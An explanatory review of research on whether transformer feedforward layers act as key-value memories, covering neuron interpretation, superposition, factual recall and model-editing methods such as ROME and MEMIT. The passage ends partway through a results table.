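# Are transformer feedforward layers pattern memories that also generalise?

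## What does a feedforward layer compute, and in what sense could it be a memory?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer, which many papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The feedforward layer holds about two thirds of the parameters in a standard block, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In one influential interpretation, this layer is a memory that compares its input with a large set of stored patterns and returns whatever training has associated with the patterns that match. The best-known version of this interpretation comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

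A memory in the everyday sense returns what someone put into it. But language models can usually give sensible completions even for sentences that nobody has written before. If feedforward layers are memories, then either retrieval from them works well for inputs that match no stored item exactly, or the sensible completions come from elsewhere in the network.

### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

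A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learns in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at the token's position in the text. Every attention layer and every feedforward layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) credits the term to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and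 these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer moves information between positions by adding to each one a weighted sum of vectors computed from the positions it can attend to. A position gets more weight when its "key" vector closely matches the current position's "query" vector.

The feedforward layer, by contrast, works on each position separately, using the same weights at all of them. Its input is a single vector, but that vector can already carry a lot of context. In "The capital of France is", the attention layers may have brought information about "capital" and "France" to the position of "is" before the feedforward layer runs. The feedforward layer can therefore match patterns that span a whole passage.

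### The layer as a sum over neurons

Write x for the vector at one position, with d entries. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here K and V are matrices with m rows and d columns, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the original transformer f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The product xKᵀ is a list of m scores, one for each row of K; each score is the dot product of x with that row, and it is large when x points in the row's direction. The function f converts the scores into coefficients. Multiplying by V then scales each row of V by its coefficient and adds up the results. With kᵢ and vᵢ for the i-th rows of K and V, the same equation reads

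FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The neuron's key kᵢ determines how strongly it responds to the input, and its value vᵢ is the vector it adds to the output. Current work, such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), still starts from this sum. But in much of the literature on model editing, including *MuEdit* (2026), "key" means the whole list of coefficients f(xKᵀ), which the second matrix maps to a single value.

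The number of neurons m is typically four times d. Geva and colleagues therefore count 8d² entries in the two feedforward matrices and 4d² in the attention layer, which is where the figure of two thirds comes from. In the original transformer, d is 512 and m is 2,048, so a feedforward layer has about 2.1 million weights.

Most current models use a gated version with a third matrix, G, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced in several variants. The most common of them, SwiGLU, is

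FF(x) = (Swish(xGᵀ) ⊙ xKᵀ)V

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Neuron i now contributes Swish(x·gᵢ)(x·kᵢ)vᵢ. Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 so that the extra matrix cost no extra parameters, and the loss on held-out text still fell, from 1.677 to 1.636. The paper offers no reason for this beyond "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

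Gating slightly complicates the memory reading, because a gated neuron's response depends on two vectors, gᵢ and kᵢ. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats the rows of K as the keys and the gate as reweighting their coefficients, but it seems more accurate to count both vectors as parts of the neuron's key. The coefficient can also be negative, which is impossible for a ReLU neuron. If x·gᵢ is strongly positive and x·kᵢ strongly negative, the gated neuron subtracts its value vector from the residual stream, as Gerstner and Schütze point out.

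Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each block has many smaller feedforward layers and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a model with 64 experts, 8 of them active at a time, and 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token. The other 9.5 billion are all feedforward weights, so in such a model feedforward layers hold well over two thirds of the parameters. Each expert has its own keys and values and computes the same sum over its own neurons.

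### The resemblance to a neural memory

Before transformers, researchers had already built neural networks with an explicit memory: a set of key vectors, a value vector for each key, and a rule for reading. Given a query x, such a memory returns

softmax(xKᵀ)V

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The usual feedforward layer, f(xKᵀ)V, differs from the softmax formula only in the function between the two matrices, which does not normalise the scores against one another.

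*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this observation to an appendix in one version of the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) built a model on it. The model replaces the feedforward layers with extra key and value vectors in each attention layer. These vectors do not depend on the text, and each position can attend to them as well as to other positions. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, the model reached 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters, matching a 209-million-parameter transformer with ordinary feedforward layers. It did poorly without the extra vectors. Keeping a separate feedforward layer and replacing its ReLU with softmax also worked less well than putting the vectors in the attention layer.

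Softmax normalises its coefficients, so a softmax memory always returns a weighted average of its stored values. A feedforward layer with ReLU has no such constraint, and can output zero or add many values together into an output far larger than any of them. Suppose three keys give scores of 2, 1 and −2. ReLU turns these into coefficients of 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns them into about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If every score then drops by 3, as might happen with an input that resembles none of the keys, the ReLU coefficients all fall to zero and the layer adds nothing. The softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores, so the memory still returns a full-strength average of its values.

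Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, measured the effect in a small German-to-English translation model. With ReLU the model scored 34.22 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With softmax it scored 33.08, apparently because weights that add up to one made the layer's output tiny compared with the residual stream it was supposed to change. Rescaling the output with an added layer normalisation brought the score back to 34.21. With 3,072 or more neurons ReLU pulled ahead again, since softmax put over 85% of the weight on the top 0.2% of slots. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two are equivalent once the rescaling is in place. That conclusion is rather strong, because they found only that the two designs translate about equally well at moderate sizes, and networks with equal scores can hold quite different things in their weights.

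### Why the formula does not settle the matter

Any network with two weight matrices and a nonlinearity between them can be written as a sum of coefficients times value vectors, even if its weights are random and it has never been trained. For example, suppose a network takes a single number x as input and has two neurons, with keys 1 and −1 and a value of 1 for each. Its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. This network has the form of a key-value memory with two entries, but nobody would describe it as remembering anything, because it applies a rule that is correct for every number.

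Irie and colleagues show that the memory form is even cheaper than this. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding, for each training input xₜ, a term that combines xₜ with the error signal eₜ that the layer received for it. The output of the trained layer for a new input x is therefore exactly

W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

where W₀ holds the weights from before training and T counts the training inputs. The training inputs serve as keys and the error signals as values, and the layer weights each stored signal by how well its input fits the new one. This holds for any linear layer that gradient descent has trained, including the matrices inside attention layers, so it cannot be what makes feedforward layers special. Nor is the decomposition unique. One can split the same trained matrix into other sets of keys and values that give identical outputs.

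The experiment by Sukhbaatar and colleagues shows that explicit key-value slots can replace the feedforward layer but, as Geva and colleagues object, it is weak evidence about what the layers of an ordinary transformer do. Geva and colleagues claim that, after training, each key matches some recognisable pattern in text and its value favours the tokens that tend to come next. This is an empirical claim that can only be tested by inspecting trained weights.

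### Memorisation, interpolation and generalisation

Suppose a network learns English past tenses from a list of verbs. Most are regular, like *walk*/*walked*. A few form families, like *sing*/*sang*, *ring*/*rang* and *spring*/*sprang*, and *go*/*went* belongs to no family.

Memorisation means that the model holds information about particular training examples that one could not infer from the rest of the data. *Went* is a clear example, because one could not infer it from other verbs. A network that correctly gives *walked* as the past tense of *walk* may have stored the pair or may work it out from other regular verbs, and the correct answer alone does not show which.

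A network generalises when it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in its training data, by using structure that those inputs share with the training data. For example, a network generalises if it produces *blicked* as the past tense of *blick*, an invented verb that was not in its training data.

Interpolation means producing an output for a new input by blending the outputs of nearby training inputs. For the invented verb *spling*, the nearest items on the list are *sing*, *ring* and *spring*, and blending their past tenses gives *splang*. Generalisation means getting the right answer for new inputs, which interpolation does not guarantee. If the list omits *bring*, for example, the same blending gives *brang* instead of *brought*.

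Exact fit means that the model reproduces every answer in the training data. A lookup table can do this but gives no answer for *blick*, which is not in the data, while a rule with a short list of exceptions can fit the data exactly and also handle *blick*. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates fit from generalisation with a standard identity, in which the expected error on new data equals the training error plus the generalisation gap. Exact fit makes the training error zero but does not determine the gap. In the paper's experiments, which included the language model GPT-2, gated layers reduced the training error faster than ungated ones, but at equal training error the gap was about the same. This gives some reason to think that findings about generalisation in the older ReLU layers carry over to gated ones, though it is far from a proof.

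Here "interpolation" always means blending, and "exact fit" means matching the data exactly, as a curve does when it passes through every point. Statisticians often call an exact fit "interpolation", even though a lookup table can fit its data exactly without blending anything. Irie and colleagues use the word informally to mean "combine" when they ask how an image generator could draw a radish walking a dog after seeing only radishes and dog-walkers.

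Extrapolation is correct behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data, such as a verb twice as long as any on the list, with sounds that no listed verb contains. A rule that adds *-ed* works just as well on such a verb as on any other. Blending may also succeed, even without close neighbours. If the input matches all the keys in a softmax memory about equally poorly, the memory returns a roughly even average of the whole list, which favours *-ed* because most of the listed verbs are regular. A correct answer far from the training data is therefore weaker evidence for a rule than it seems.

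The claim that feedforward layers are memories that generalise splits into three questions. Do their keys and values store particular content from the training data? When an input falls between stored patterns, does retrieval blend them? Does that blending explain why the model succeeds on new inputs? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a network could store *sang* and *rang* in its feedforward layers and blend them when given a similar verb, but still produce *splang* mostly because of its embeddings or attention layers.

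## What do individual feedforward neurons respond to, and what do they write?

Geva and colleagues tested their claim on a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feedforward layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536, and the researchers picked 10 at random from each layer.

### What the keys match

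For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the coefficient at every position in the training set. For example, the sentence "I love dogs" gives a neuron three coefficients, one for each of the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in natural language processing then read each neuron's 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. They noted any pattern that at least three prefixes shared, and labelled it shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a topic).

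The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65 to 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one of them. Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes". Semantic patterns are more common in the upper layers. A neuron in layer 13 responds to prefixes that end partway through a time range, like "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows, whatever the last word is. Deleting the last token of a prefix also changed the coefficients less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with this shift from shallow to semantic patterns.

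A neuron in layer 5 shows how loose a pattern can be. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", but some are about pressing buttons in video games, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move. The annotator recorded two patterns, one for the word and one for news.

None of these patterns is specific to one training example. A neuron that detects time ranges in the training data will presumably detect them in new text too, so its key stores a pattern shared by many sentences, which is not memorisation in the sense defined above. The study does not rule out that some neurons store individual passages, because the annotators looked only for patterns that recur across several prefixes.

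### What the values write

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value vector by multiplying it by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores. This ranks the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens by how much the neuron raises each token's score. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed, in the training data, the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. The rate rose from layer 11 onwards, but only to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random.

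The rate is low partly because the test is strict. A neuron whose value gives high probability to words for drinks fails if its top token is "tea" and its strongest prefix continued with "coffee". A few neurons do much better when the test covers their 50 strongest prefixes instead of one. The top token of one neuron in layer 15 is "part", which followed 46 of its 50 strongest prefixes, including one that ends "owing in large". But of the 100 values with the most confident top token, 54 did not match the continuation of any of their 50 strongest prefixes.

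The comparison with chance is also too generous because it assumes a guess drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. Always guessing "the" would do about as well on ordinary text as these neurons did at their best, since "the" makes up about 5% of English text. A fairer baseline would pair each value with the strongest prefix of some other neuron. The 3.5% is evidence that certain upper-layer neurons connect a context with its likely next word, and the individual examples make this fairly convincing, but it is not evidence that a typical neuron does so.

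In the lower layers, the near-zero rate may come from the reading method, which assumes that early layers write in the same directions that the output matrix reads. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and measured the angle between each layer's contribution, converted into token scores, and the model's final scores. The feedforward contributions stayed at about 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55 degrees. A contribution nearly at a right angle to the final scores does little to produce the prediction directly, but later layers can still use it. A lower-layer value could therefore fail the next-token test and still hold something the model needs.

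In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) dropped the earlier requirement that a value predict the next token. They asked annotators whether the 30 tokens that a value vector promotes most have anything in common. In the WikiText model, 55.1% of these tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The average value vector had 1.5 concepts in the WikiText model and 1.1 in GPT-2, and values with concepts appeared in every layer.

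The random vectors are an important control because, in the WikiText model, annotators still assigned over a fifth of these vectors' tokens to a concept. The earlier study of keys had no such control and relied on the argument that three out of 25 prefixes would rarely share a pattern by accident. Some of the 3.6 patterns it found per neuron may therefore be accidental.

### Hundreds of neurons at once

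Geva and colleagues next ran the WikiText model on 4,000 prefixes it had not seen in training. Between 10 and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical prefix, so the layer was adding up roughly 400 to 2,000 value vectors. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output matched none of its neurons' top tokens. This also held in the upper layers, where the values are easier to read.

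A token can get the highest total score by scoring fairly well with many neurons, even if none of them ranks it first. Suppose one active neuron adds 3 to the score of "tea" and 2 to the score of "cup", and another adds 3 to "saucer" and 2 to "cup". "Cup" then gets a total of 4, and the other two words get 3 each. The model's final softmax raises e to the power of each score, so adding to a token's score multiplies its probability (before rescaling). Each neuron multiplies this value for "cup" by e², or about 7.4, and the two together multiply it by about 55, compared with about 20 for "tea" and "saucer".

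In the remaining cases, at least one neuron had the same top token as the layer. In 60% of these, the token was a common word like "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, which is the closest thing to a lookup in their results.

More often, though, the top token of the layer's summed output is not the top token of any single entry, so reading the layer as a lookup table with one answer per row is misleading. Summing also makes new outputs possible, because two patterns that never occurred together in training can both match a new sentence and both contribute. But summing does not guarantee that the output will be sensible.

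A whole layer's output is harder to interpret than what its individual neurons write. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues also applied their concept test to the outputs of whole layers. Leaving aside function words and punctuation, only 19.7% of the top tokens in the WikiText model belonged to a concept, and 11.8% in GPT-2. A layer's output also doesn't decide the model's prediction by itself. In the WikiText model, adding a feedforward layer's output to the residual stream left the top token unchanged in the vast majority of cases. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first.

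Newer and larger models seem to combine even more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token, counted over all layers, rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

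### Changing neurons on purpose

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and its vocabulary rankings show what correlates with its activity, but researchers have to intervene to find out what the neuron does. Geva and colleagues increased the weight of just 10 value vectors in GPT-2, chosen for the concepts those vectors promote, and the toxicity of the model's generated text fell by almost half. Researchers can therefore learn something about what the model will write from the concepts that annotators identify in the value vectors.

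Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, used a synthetic task that requires different operations for different inputs, such as a sum or a maximum. They found separate groups of neurons for these two operations. Disabling either group impaired its own operation and spared the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. They also found sparse activity and some specialisation for nouns and verbs in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They present these results as evidence for a key-value memory. The ablation is good evidence that neurons specialise, but it doesn't show much about whether they store content from the training data, because finding a sum or a maximum means computing an answer.

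### Neurons with several meanings

The "press" neuron responds mostly to a single word, but other neurons respond to inputs with no obvious connection. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons were like this, it would be hard to describe a key as one stored pattern.

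The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also have several meanings without superposition, for instance if the features are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference.

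From 2023, many researchers stopped studying neurons directly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra step helps. In one test, a language model summarises what activates a neuron or feature and uses the summary to predict its activity on other text. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features scored 0.78. But neurons in a randomly initialised network scored 0.68, so the test hardly separates trained neurons from untrained ones.

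One of the researchers also looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from that layer, without knowing which were which. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but most of the neurons and features were uninterpretable. This looks very different from the earlier finding of a pattern for every neuron, but the two studies used different models and different standards. Geva's annotators needed only three similar prefixes out of 25 to count a pattern.

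The features that autoencoders and related tools find may also not belong to the original layer. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. About 41% of the neurons had no similar vector among the transcoder's features, and 66% of the features had no similar neuron. Another reason to return to neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traced the units that produce a behaviour and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

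The most optimistic estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since a gated neuron can either add or subtract its value. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure.

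Better tools and newer models probably explain part of this jump, but the count also depends on what one considers a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata considers this one job with offshoots, while a stricter annotator might count two or three. The example bears on both memory and generalisation, because a key that at first matched a string of letters came to match another phrase with the same meaning.

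A neuron always writes some multiple of the same value vector, and much of the apparent confusion about its meaning disappears if one looks at that output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated meanings, but its output is the same in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

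Shone and Dunlap read the values with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an average of derivatives over many token positions. Unlike direct multiplication by the output matrix, the J-lens accounts for what later layers do with a vector. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This adds to the suspicion that Geva's near-zero rates in the lower layers came more from the reading method than from the neurons.

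### Do the strongest examples mislead?

Most of these descriptions start from the inputs that activate a neuron most, which are very rare. In the WikiText model, an average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all positions, or around ten million times in the training set, and Geva's annotators read 25 of those cases. The neuron could be doing something quite different in the others.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) avoid choosing examples by reading the weights directly. They search for vectors that stay close to a neuron's weight vector but give extreme scores to only a few tokens. After finding one, which they call a vocabulary channel, they mask its main tokens and search again, up to 50 times per weight vector. When they removed a channel from the weights that control whether a neuron fires, the neuron's response to inputs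 matching that channel fell towards zero and its other responses stayed about the same. Some drop is expected, because removing a channel removes the direction that best matches those inputs, but the small effect on other inputs suggests that the channels are fairly separate.

Avrahamy and colleagues then had a language model judge which of two descriptions better explained an activation. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by how strongly they activated the neuron, descriptions built from channels beat the best descriptions built from top examples in 63 to 69% of comparisons. This supports the objection, since the top examples explained even slightly lower-ranked activations poorly. Rank 500 is still a strong response in a large corpus, so the comparison provides little evidence about ordinary activation levels. The channels are also far from complete, since a judge given an input that strongly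 activated a neuron picked the matching channel description out of five in 49 to 60% of cases, where guessing would give 20%.

Another answer is that weak activations matter little. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But the experiment left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai.

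This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In a corpus as large as WikiText-103, the top 3% of activations would be about three million cases, and the top 25 may not represent them. Cammarata's essay describes a neuron that responds most strongly to text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the time. If many neurons are like this, the strongest examples make their patterns look narrower, and more like stored items, than they are.

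## Do feedforward layers hold a language model's facts?

The neurons described so far mostly respond to patterns that many texts share, such as time ranges or a repeated word. Facts about particular people and things are a harder test of the memory interpretation, because most of them are arbitrary. Nobody could infer from other athletes' sports that Michael Jordan played basketball, so a model that correctly completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has almost certainly memorised the answer. Researchers have tried to find which of a model's weights hold such facts. They usually write a fact as a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an object (basketball).

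### One fact, step by step

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two pretrained models recall facts such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple". The models were GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

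The first step happens at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music". The vector at this position gains information about the subject as it passes through the layers. To measure this, the researchers converted the vector into token scores at each layer and calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50% in the upper layers. For the averaged embeddings of the name's tokens, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the information comes from the layers.

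It comes mainly from the feedforward layers. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive early feedforward layers to zero at this position in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

The answer has to appear at the last token of the prompt, "by", and only attention can carry information there from "Music". The researchers blocked attention from the last position to either the relation words or the subject, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation words cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, with the effect peaking in later layers. The model apparently brings the relation to the last position first, then uses it to pick the right attribute from the subject's vector.

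In GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's answer as its top token for 68.2% of prompts. At least one feedforward layer's output did for 31.3%. When an attention layer's top token matched the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

Attention layers also seem to store some facts themselves. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate weighted sums. In 30.2% of the matching cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2.

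The Wikipedia measure counts related words, whether or not they are true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The early feedforward layers evidently retrieve many associations, some of them wrong, and later layers have to select among them.

### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to trace each fact to a handful of neurons. They used BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks in a text. Their smaller version of it has 12 feedforward layers with 3,072 neurons each. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by

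w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is z, and P′ is the derivative of P. A neuron gets a high score if the probability rises a lot as its activation goes from zero to its normal value. The researchers repeated this with several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them.

They found 4.13 such "knowledge neurons" per fact on average, across 27,738 facts. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect.

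The small number of neurons per fact is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average count for each relation fell between two and five. The suppression test is also somewhat circular, because they selected neurons using a score that already measures the effect of suppressing each one. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score above equals P(w) − P(0), which is exactly the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero.

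A more independent test used fresh text from the web. The knowledge neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the object (with the object masked), and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject. But individual examples suggest that the neurons respond largely to the relation. The neurons for Dublin being the capital of Ireland may partly be neurons for capital cities, since they responded most strongly to a sentence about "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and only weakly to one that called Dublin an "iconic destination".

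These neurons also don't usually determine the answer. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on larger models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66 to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for whole layers instead, using a method called causal tracing. The model first processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers then run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops it from predicting "Seattle". They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector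 carries information the model needs for its answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feedforward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results agree well with the step-by-step account by Geva and colleagues, although they put more weight on the earliest feedforward layers.

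The noise hides which subject the prompt is about, so a vector that only identifies the subject as the Space Needle could restore the answer without containing anything about Seattle. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by restoring a vector while holding the feedforward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, and vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no such difference. The middle feedforward layers therefore seem to add something that the model needs after it has received the name.

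Whether factual recall depends more on feedforward layers or on attention may vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feedforward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that recall in the newer Qwen-type models depends more on attention. Figures from GPT-2 may therefore not apply to every current model.

### Writing a new key-value pair

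If a feedforward layer is a memory, it should be possible to write to it. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this by changing only the layer's second matrix, V. In model editing, the "key" is usually the whole list of coefficients, c = f(xKᵀ), and the "value" is the layer's output, cV.

To make GPT-2 place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers take the list of coefficients at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over about 50 random preceding texts. This list, c\*, is the new key. They then use gradient descent to find an output vector v\* that makes the rest of the network predict "Paris". The search also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. The last step is to change V so that c\* gives v\* and other keys give nearly what they gave before. The solution adds to V a column vector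 times a row vector, which is called a rank-one matrix. After the edit, the layer's output for any coefficients c is

cV + s(c)(v\* − c\*V), where s(c) = cC⁻¹c\*ᵀ / c\*C⁻¹c\*ᵀ

Here C is a matrix that records how strongly each coefficient is active on ordinary text, and how strongly pairs of coefficients are active together. The term in brackets is the change the edit requires, and s(c) is the share of that change that an input with coefficients c receives. For the edited subject, c equals c\*, so the share is 1 and the output is exactly v\*.

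Suppose the layer has only three neurons, c\* is (3, 4, 0), and another subject has coefficients (0, 1, 5). If C is the identity matrix, the other subject's share is 4/25, or 16%. If the second neuron is very active on ordinary text, so that its entry in C is 4 instead of 1, the share drops to 1/13, or about 8%. Dividing by C makes the edit rely on whatever is distinctive about the subject. The edit still affects other inputs in proportion to how much their coefficients resemble the new key. This can help when the same subject appears in a new sentence, but it can also change facts about other subjects.

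Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After they edited that statement into GPT-2 XL, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who was known for" with "inventing the first vaccine". It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edit therefore affected sentences that the researchers had not used to make it, without changing the model's description of at least one similar scientist.

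ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several feedforward layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) and solves for all the new key-value pairs together. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the two methods have the same objective, but ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. This lets MEMIT balance errors across many facts.

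The table shows the share of CounterFact cases in which the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one, on the original prompt and on rephrased prompts. The last column shows the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer still had the higher probability.

| Model and edit | New answer | New answer, rephrased | Similar subjects correct |
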